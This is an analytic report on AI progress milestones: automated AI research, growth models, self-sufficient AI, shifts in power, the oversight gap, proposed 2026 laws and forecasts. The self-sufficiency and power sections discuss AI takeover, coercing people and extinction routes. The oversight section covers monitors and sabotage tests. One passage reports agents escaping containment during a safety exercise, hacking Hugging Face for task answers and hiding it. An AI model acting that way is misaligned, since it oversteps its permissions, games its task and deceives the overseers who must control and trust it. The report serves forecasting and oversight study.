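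In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own. It gives about 50% for software improvements, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The loops with better odds are also slower to start, because new designs must reach factories or new factories must open.

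### From cognitive parity to an industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse divide the path from AI research to a transformed economy into three stages.

They begin with *cognitive parity*, when AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, and contribute as much of it as human researchers do. (Cotra's parity is a different test.) In March 2025 they expected cognitive parity within two decades and thought it could come well within one.

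AI research effort would then keep growing much faster than human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI models become about ten times as efficient each year and that the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a workforce of 100,000 AI researchers would grow to match the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, this would take just under three years.

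This growth would lead to a *technology explosion*, with a century of progress at the usual pace in ten years or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would require research effort to grow roughly 1,000-fold over the decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a software explosion, effort grows ten million-fold. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

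They care about this milestone because events would speed up but people would not think any faster. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The tenfold allowance for experiments depends on an assumption that Jones and Tonetti would reject. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine thinking with physical inputs in the Cobb-Douglas form, giving thinking a weight of 0.7. In that form σ equals 1, so research effort has no ceiling. For lower values, with the same weight and a fixed number of laboratories, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives these ceilings:

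| σ | Most that unlimited AI thinking could multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 37 times |
| 0.9 | About 50,000 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

A 1,000-fold increase would require σ to be at least about 0.85. If σ is lower, no number of additional AI researchers would be enough, and laboratories would have to expand or research would have to depend less on them.

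MacAskill and Moorhouse offer reasons to expect both. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and an average of 100 years' progress across all fields could include very little in medicine. AI could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments. The rewards for building more laboratories would also be enormous. These points make a ceiling of 1.7 look much too low for research as a whole. They give less reason to expect rapid progress on a particular drug, which may still need years of trials in people.

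The final stage is an *industrial explosion*, in which AI and robots build more factories, power stations and robots with little human labour. If an automated factory takes two years to build the equivalent of itself, and its owners use 75% of its capacity for this, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

Robots might multiply faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works nearly all day and night, doing the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. It earns $250,000 a year and has $25,000 in running costs, so it pays for itself in less than six months, and the owner can buy more.

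The example works only while the price of the robot's labour holds. As robots became common, competition between them would lower it. If the price of one person's work fell to $10,000 a year, the robot would earn $50,000, or $25,000 after costs. That 25% return would be enough to double the number of robots in about three years. Cheaper robots would partly offset the lower return. MacAskill and Moorhouse give doubling times from a few months to a few years, and the slower end seems easier to defend.

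### The case for automating ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They think forecasters focus too much on automating research and development.

Their case starts with American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute roughly a fifth of this growth, or about 0.4 percentage points, to private and public R&D. About half came from capital, as workers got more and better equipment, and the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on researchers' labour.

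They then compare elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The figure for labour is about 0.6, roughly five times their estimate for R&D. On these numbers, doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by 9%. Even with a more generous R&D estimate of 0.3, doubling R&D would raise output by only 23%.

Erdil and Barnett also think that full automation of research will come late. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for one of the five most important. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could do most other jobs too. They therefore expect waves of disruption in the labour market before any explosion in growth or technology,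 so the explosion would not take anyone by surprise.

Erdil has a commercial interest in this view. According to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He also expects AI to transform the economy, which he thinks will eventually double every year or two.

The historical figures probably understate how much research contributes to output. Much of the equipment counted as capital exists only because somebody invented it, and giving workers more of the same machines would soon stop raising output. The comparison also changes if AI workers are scarce. Research has a fifth of the effect on output but takes only a twentieth of the labour, so an extra AI worker would add about four times as much to output in research as in an average job, before counting the cost of laboratory equipment. Companies might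 still put the worker in an average job, because most of the benefit of research goes to people who don't pay for it.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* replies that AI research could be among the first jobs to be automated, even if medical research is not. AI researchers have very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even when AI is expensive to run. Few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies know the work better than any other. Research can also tolerate mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time.

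The same reply argues that the kind of automation that adds most to growth may not matter most. A country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the first country's economy grew more slowly. Competing governments would then have reasons to automate research first.

A critic of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* asked on the forum LessWrong whether curing all disease would be worth more than any gain in output. A co-author replied that they were not belittling technological progress, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour. Their claim, the co-author said, was that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. This answer is fair, but it limits the claim to output, so a forecaster who cares about health or military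 power can accept it and still watch research most closely.

Evidence from 2026 supports the critics on timing within the AI industry. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while the world economy grew at an ordinary rate. But AI had only partly automated one unusual kind of research, much of it done on a computer, so this is weak evidence that AI will take over medical research before office work.

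### Growth, wages and jobs

The expected effects depend on which work AI takes over.

| What AI automates | Growth | Wages and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI software research, and 5% of work elsewhere | Explosive within six years, in Davidson and colleagues' simulation | Few direct losses at first, since few people do this research |
| All R&D and nothing else | At least a few percentage points more a year, according to Epoch AI | Most jobs remain |
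| All cognitive work | A one-off gain of just under a fifth, according to Jones and Tonetti | Office workers have to move to physical work, where they could push wages down |
| Nearly all work | Perhaps ten times today's rate or more, according to Epoch AI | Waves of job losses over years or decades |
| Robots and factories that build more of themselves | Industrial output doubles every few months or years, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse | Human labour no longer limits output |

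Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so it can rise while that share falls. If output per worker doubled and labour's share fell by a third, average pay would still rise by a third.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero if machines can do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, the share eventually rises towards 100%, because machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all spending goes on what only people can do. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years in both cases, so growth statistics would not help workers tell which outcome was coming.

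By late 2026 the economy showed little sign of any of these milestones. The IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% that year, which works out to about 2% per person. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation starts at about that rate, while their fast one starts at 4.2%. The comparison is rough because their simulations describe the United States.

Smaller effects of AI could be hard to see in total growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts it at 0.7. World growth was expected to fall by 0.4 points between 2025 and 2026 while oil prices were high, so one year's growth figure isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

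Wages are also hard to interpret, because labour's share of income was falling before AI could have had much effect. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A further fall in labour's share would not by itself show that AI was replacing workers. Employment in software is a more direct test, and companies still needed engineers even where AI wrote nearly all the code.

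AI could do harm even if growth stayed slow. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the risks. Machines must take over nearly every link in the chain to raise output a great deal, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would barely raise growth, but it could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

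## Self-sufficient AI and shifts in power

Every AI system in use in 2026 depends on people to keep its chips powered, cooled and repaired. Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, from Planned Obsolescence, is reached when AI systems and their machines could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. As long as AI needs people, people can in principle stop it by refusing to work, so the milestone matters to forecasters who worry about who holds power.

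### What self-sufficiency requires

To keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on. With today's kind of hardware, that would require fleets of robots to look after power stations, cables and buildings. To multiply, the systems could start by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need new chips and more data centres and power stations. Making the chips would involve mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching the wafers with lithography machines.

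The word "indefinitely" means the systems would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what humans know. An AI population that could last thirty years on stockpiled spare parts would not meet the definition, even though it would outlive humanity.

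Capability alone does not make AI self-sufficient either. Suppose that by 2035 AI can operate robots well enough to run a power station, but few robots exist and electricity companies still employ people to run their stations. If everyone died, the AI would probably lose power before it could build the robots it needed, although Cotra allows that it might find a creative way to avoid this.

She also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining workers are. The full test would require every human to be dead, so no one can run it. A partial test, such as running a chip factory for a year with nobody inside, would miss any work that people still did at the factory's suppliers.

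### Automating the production of AI

Planned Obsolescence also applies Cotra's grades of automation (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power stations that AI depends on.

Production reaches adequacy when machines alone could make at least some new AI hardware. This is slightly easier to reach than self-sufficiency. If 10% of chips wear out each year and the machines can replace only half of those, production is adequate but not self-sufficient. The stock of chips shrinks by 5% a year, or about 40% in a decade, and the AI population eventually dies out.

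Parity is harder to apply to production than to research. Nobody can make an advanced chip by hand, so losing all the machines would stop production, and AI would reach parity at the same time as adequacy. The comparison is informative only if it assumes that people lose the AI but keep the factory equipment.

At supremacy, people would only get in the way. Cotra argues that AI and robots with a wide range of physical and scientific skills would also beat people at any contest with a measurable physical result, such as launching something into space or blowing something up. By then, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

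It seems fair to infer that armies without people would fight better, but it is less certain that every government would adopt one. A government that feared its AI, or whoever controlled it, might keep human soldiers even if that made its army weaker, especially if it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But competition would push governments to replace their soldiers, since a country that kept them could lose to one that didn't.

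### The link to human extinction

An AI that killed all humans before it could keep itself running would soon stop working. Cotra therefore sees self-sufficiency as mechanically connected to the risk that AI kills everyone, and so as a more useful milestone than AGI for studying that risk.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, came to a similar condition by studying how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that his team found this would be very hard, though not impossible. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would still have to infect isolated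 communities or kill them some other way. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of powerful industrial greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support after society collapsed. The last requirement is weaker than self-sufficiency, because an AI with ten years of spare parts might have time to hunt down survivors even if it could not build a chip factory. In the greenhouse gas scenario, an AI that did not care about its own survival might not need even ten years, because the gases persist for centuries and it could shut down after releasing them.

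An AI could therefore cause human extinction before it was self-sufficient, but only if it had unusual goals or a short-sighted plan. The more serious limit is that people could lose control much earlier. Cotra accepts that AI might take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for physical work, and that it might trick or coerce them into building whatever it lacked. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI in control would have no need to hurry, since people would be unlikely to regain control. Precautions against a takeover may be needed years before AI becomes self-sufficient, and Cotra warns against waiting until then to take them.

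The milestone can still help with nearer risks. Cotra expects that a model that tried to take over in 2026 would take steps to depend less on people, and developers could watch for those steps.

### Why self-sufficiency might take fifty years

At the start of 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. The two debate their reasons in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

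In his years of reporting on robots, Lee has found that they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, although they needed no obvious breakthrough. Lee doesn't think anyone is close to building a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities. After the first one is built, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach the 100 million or a billion cheap ones that could replace human workers.

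Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that they aren't very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. A robot has to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it, and no robot hand has touch sensors like a human hand's. Robots also break, and one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. A human body, by comparison, can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

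The size of a robot workforce depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. If manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. If production triples annually, they will pass 100 million in the tenth. But if production doubles annually and each robot lasts only a week, only about 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year. Cotra's forecast requires durable robots, and either very fast growth in production or far fewer robots than Lee has in mind.

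Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

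Lee and Cotra disagree about whether automating this work would be profitable. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, so replacing the remaining workers would save wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that they lack expertise rather than workers.

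Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra, raised the harder problem that chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, and automating the production of an obscure component earns little. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these obscure jobs too, much as language models learned coding, essays and history questions together from one broad body of training data. If robots instead have to be trained separately for each kind of work, the least profitable tasks could still require people for a very long time.

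Cotra's forecast also includes a route that skips most of this, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee concedes that a smart enough AI would probably find some solution, so he does not argue strongly for "never". But he thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### Counting the people AI still needs

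Cotra would also like to track how many people the AI population depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could take over with the help of a small group of willing or coerced people, so the decline matters long before the number reaches zero.

Lee doubts that the number of people an AI needs could fall to around a thousand while it still needed any. The jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and at particular mines in Chile, and each needs somebody nearby. He also argues that an AI that could manage with a thousand people could probably manage with unreliable robots instead, by constantly repairing them.

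But people could lose much of their bargaining power even if their numbers don't fall. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could run a whole society by telling people wearing cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. He hopes people would refuse. Someone who only follows instructions is easier to replace than an engineer who understands the machine, so a count of workers should also record what they know.

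Cotra and Lee would both watch the number, cost and quality of robots over the next few years, but they differ on what would count as progress towards self-sufficiency. Any automation of chip and power production would make Cotra more confident in her forecast. Lee looks for humanoid robots in particular, because specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job still need a person for the rest.

### Whether a lead in AI research would last

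Automated AI research could shift power between companies or countries well before AI is self-sufficient. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The argument is that automation makes a small lead in time much more valuable. Suppose two developers follow the same path, six months apart. At the ordinary pace of research, the leader is six months of progress ahead. If automation makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the same six months yield five years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to design new weapons or break into the rival's computers.

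The follower is still only six months behind, though, and will get the same systems unless the leader prevents it. If progress slows as software approaches its limits, the follower catches up. So automation may give the leader a brief opportunity, but the leader must use it to gain a lasting advantage, for example by sabotaging the follower or cornering the chip supply.

Whether an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in power also depends on which abilities come first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI capable of finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters whether defenders can use it before attackers do. They add that even a strong offensive advantage might go unused if using it would be catastrophic. Some scholars argue that this has been true of nuclear weapons, though others disagree.

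A rival might also steal what the leader has. Lifland and colleagues warned in November 2026 that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they are right, being first is less of an advantage than Trump suggests.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run large numbers of copies, and more chips to test the copies' ideas. The weights also go out of date. If AI progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a model stolen three months ago is two and a half years of ordinary progress behind. A stolen training recipe stays useful longer because the thief can adapt it to train later models. Theft would therefore help a rival most if it already has plenty of computing power and lacks only the methods.

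### Power inside a company

Today, a company that wants to build something dangerous needs many researchers to agree to work on it, and any of them can object, resign or warn the public. Chan and colleagues worry that if AI replaced most of those people, a handful of executives could decide to build it with few checks from inside or outside the company.

AI leaves more evidence of its work than people do. It produces logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor it constantly, which human staff would not tolerate. A board or regulator could use those records to supervise a company more closely. But the executives would control the records, so this helps only if someone else has a right to see them.

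Outsiders would keep another kind of leverage for a while, because a company with fully automated research would still buy its chips and electricity from others, and a government could cut off either. That leverage would weaken as AI production became automated too. Similarly, a state with an automated army and economy could worry less about strikes or soldiers refusing orders. Concentration of power therefore depends on both domains that Cotra grades, since automating research affects who makes decisions inside a company and automating production affects who can stop it from outside.

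### The oversight gap

People can also lose control of AI research even if nobody tries to seize it. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it.

Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, providing better monitoring tools and making fewer mistakes than people. It could widen the gap by producing more work than anyone can read, in forms that are hard to follow. Staff who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress also makes each decision to train a new model more consequential, because it could bring a much larger jump in ability.

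Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a week and its staff check 800. After automation it runs 10,000, and with AI tools the staff check 9,000. The share they check rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of unchecked experiments grows from 200 to 1,000. If the AI makes mistakes a fifth as often as people did, the number of mistakes in unchecked work stays the same. Forecasting how many mistakes go uncaught therefore requires knowing the volume of work, the error rate and the quality of the checks.

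A cautious regulator and a company in a hurry would disagree about how much oversight is needed in research. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can say what the right amount is, so they focus on changes in the need for oversight. They propose 14 measures for companies and governments to use in combination. For instance, it would be a bad sign if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work. Companies could also instruct an AI to sabotage research and count how often their monitors catch it, although this would not show how often AI attempts sabotage unprompted.

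Real incidents provide some evidence on that. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

### Milestones in the proposed laws of 2026

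Legislators who want to act before such a shift in power have to write a milestone into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban some kinds of AI permanently and pause others. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress. The bill's definitions are still useful for testing whether officials could recognise these milestones in time.

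| Milestone | Wording | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Trained with 10^25 or more operations | Chips and training time, even before training starts |
| Superintelligence, by performance | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Test results, but no agreed list of tests exists |
| Superintelligence, by danger | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Indirect signs only |
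| Precursor trait: research | Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Company records of speed, staffing and AI use |
| Precursor trait: self-modification | Can modify its own functions | Experiments, once someone defines "functions" |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not defined | Nothing yet |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) takes its computing threshold from the bill's official summary. This threshold is by far the easiest to apply, but developers had already trained models well above it by early 2025, so crossing it gives no warning of anything new. The capability it corresponds to also rises over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, in three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 6 × 10^23, well below the threshold.

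Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover most versions of AGI. Under the bill they introduced, a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence. Like many definitions of AGI, both versions leave open which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison, so a company and a regulator could argue for years over whether a system qualified.

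Defining superintelligence by danger comes closer to what the sponsors fear. British supporters of a ban also appeal to danger, and Pinsent Masons quotes one who called superintelligent AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But whether a system could overpower humanity depends on human defences as well as on the AI, and nobody can test it safely, so officials might only be sure after it had happened.

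The precursor traits are meant to solve this by triggering the ban earlier. They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and deceiving humans, and any one of them would make a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, points out that the sponsors' press release described existing models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' models would already be illegal under the bill. People who want an immediate halt may not mind, but a trait that existing systems already have can't be used to tell when superintelligence is near.

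The bill does not specify how much automation counts, and Reason notes that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it. In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement alone, which would depend entirely on how that term is defined.

A legislator could fill the gap with one of the tests forecasters already use, such as whether the pace of progress has doubled, or whether it would slow by less than 25% if the staff left. Both tests require private company data. METR spent eleven weeks with unusual access to one company and still estimated the acceleration only as a range of 1.3 to 3, so a regulator might not learn that a company had met such a test until months later.

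Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track how well AI does AI research on its own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including how much work AI completes without human review. Officials would not have to agree on a threshold first, and they could use regular figures to see how quickly AI was approaching one. However, the power to ask would be part of testing agreements between the government and companies, so it might not reach a company that had not signed one. The bill would also require tests of research ability before a model's public release, but by then the company might have been using the model for months to build the next one.

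## The forecast order and spacing of the milestones

Anyone who writes a milestone into law needs a rough idea of when it will be reached, so that the law can take effect first. Forecasts made in 2026 put the main milestones anywhere from 2027 to the 2070s. Much of that spread exists because forecasters were predicting different events and assuming different conditions.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in August and revised them in November. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his medians from the spring alongside Cotra's. Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (2026).

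| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Median or stated chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI coders | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Automated Coder | Halstead, August 2026 | January 2029 | The same |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 | The same |
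| Superhuman AI Researcher: worth more to a company than the world's best researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-expert-dominating AI: can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same |
| AI research parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the humans | Cotra, spring 2026 | Early 2030 | None stated |
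| AI research parity | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Early 2031 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
| 99% of AI research automated | METR, February 2026 | 2032 | No wall and no deliberate slowdown |
| AI production parity: the same test for chips, power and the rest of the supply chain | Cotra, spring 2026 | Mid-2032 | None stated |
| AGI, by Metaculus's four conditions | Metaculus, February 2026 | 2033 | None stated |
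| Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Late 2034 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
| AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals at no more than five times their cost | Forecasting Research Institute experts, April and May 2026 | 2050 | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| Self-sufficient AI: could survive and multiply without people | Cotra, January 2026 | More likely than not within ten years | None stated |
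| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | About 50 years away | None stated |

Forecasters mostly expect AI to take over coding, then AI research, then the physical industries that keep AI running. Part of that order follows from the definitions, since a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder. Broad expertise is harder to place in the order. Greenblatt's median for top-expert-dominating AI falls in the second half of 2034, too close to his median for production and warfare to tell which he expects first.

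The expert panel's date is well over a decade later than most of the others. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The same experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. They seem to expect about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms professionals in general.

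On questions that already have answers, the panel has predicted slower progress than occurred. Its median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern over eighteen months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show how much earlier, because most of the twenty-year wait comes after anything on which forecasters have a track record.

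### A year of revisions at the AI Futures Project

In the eight months to August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder moved much faster than the calendar.

| Median for the Automated Coder | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about four years to fifteen months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the April revision largely to METR's time horizon, which was growing faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also shortened the tasks that an Automated Coder must complete with 80% success from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the shorter requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

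In August the group added a simpler method based on uplift. If u is how much AI speeds up engineers today, U is the speed-up at which an Automated Coder arrives, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If u − 1 instead doubles every 3.5 months, as the group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. If engineers were already four times as fast (u = 4), as the staff reported in April, the date is September 2027 even with the five-month doubling time.

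Kokotajlo got similar dates from extrapolating revenue and from extrapolating time horizons. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters to fit their existing beliefs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed more about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive than you would expect from their medians. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. They disagreed much more about how long it might take if something went wrong, with 90th percentiles of April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

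Lifland and colleagues used METR's November report on Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. The whole group now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's view must have changed even more, because if a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, an Automated Coder is likely by then too, and his August median for an Automated Coder was January 2030.

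The group used several methods to reach its new forecast. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's graph of how many tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups its staff report gives mid-2028. When the group kept only runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on METR's report or on other data from Anthropic.

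Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI was helping so much. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full effect should be larger. Tadepalli expects it to be somewhat larger, but it would have to be much larger to support a forecast of 2027.

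Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the move towards earlier dates but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a safer reading of the evidence, since a forecast that moves by two years in three months, mostly because of one report on one company, could move back.

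### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether the growth of time horizons accelerates, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore built a model for METR with only eight parameters and no time horizons.

Let f be the share of AI research that AI has automated, E the effective compute of the best AI, and E₀ the level at which it can automate half the work. The model assumes

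f/(1 − f) = (E/E₀)^v

where v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. At 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, the ratio of automated to unautomated work is 0.6. At 99% automation it is 99, so it has to grow 165-fold.

How much effective compute has to grow depends heavily on v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the middle of that range, 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. It was growing about 13-fold a year, with software improving 5-fold and computing power growing 2.6-fold. If that rate stayed constant, the milestone would arrive in autumn 2031, or at the start of 2029 with 1/v at 1.5 and in spring 2034 with 1/v at 4.2.

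The full model's median is a little later, in 2032. The model includes the extra speed from automation, but also slower growth in staff and computing power from 2029 and the rising difficulty of improving software. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on about fifteen hours of work and parameters he calls "basically educated guesses".

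Progress in the model is very fast even without the AI Futures Project's more dramatic assumptions, with most runs reaching 300 to 3,000 times the original research output by 2035. But the model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it can't be used to predict the time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### What sets the gaps

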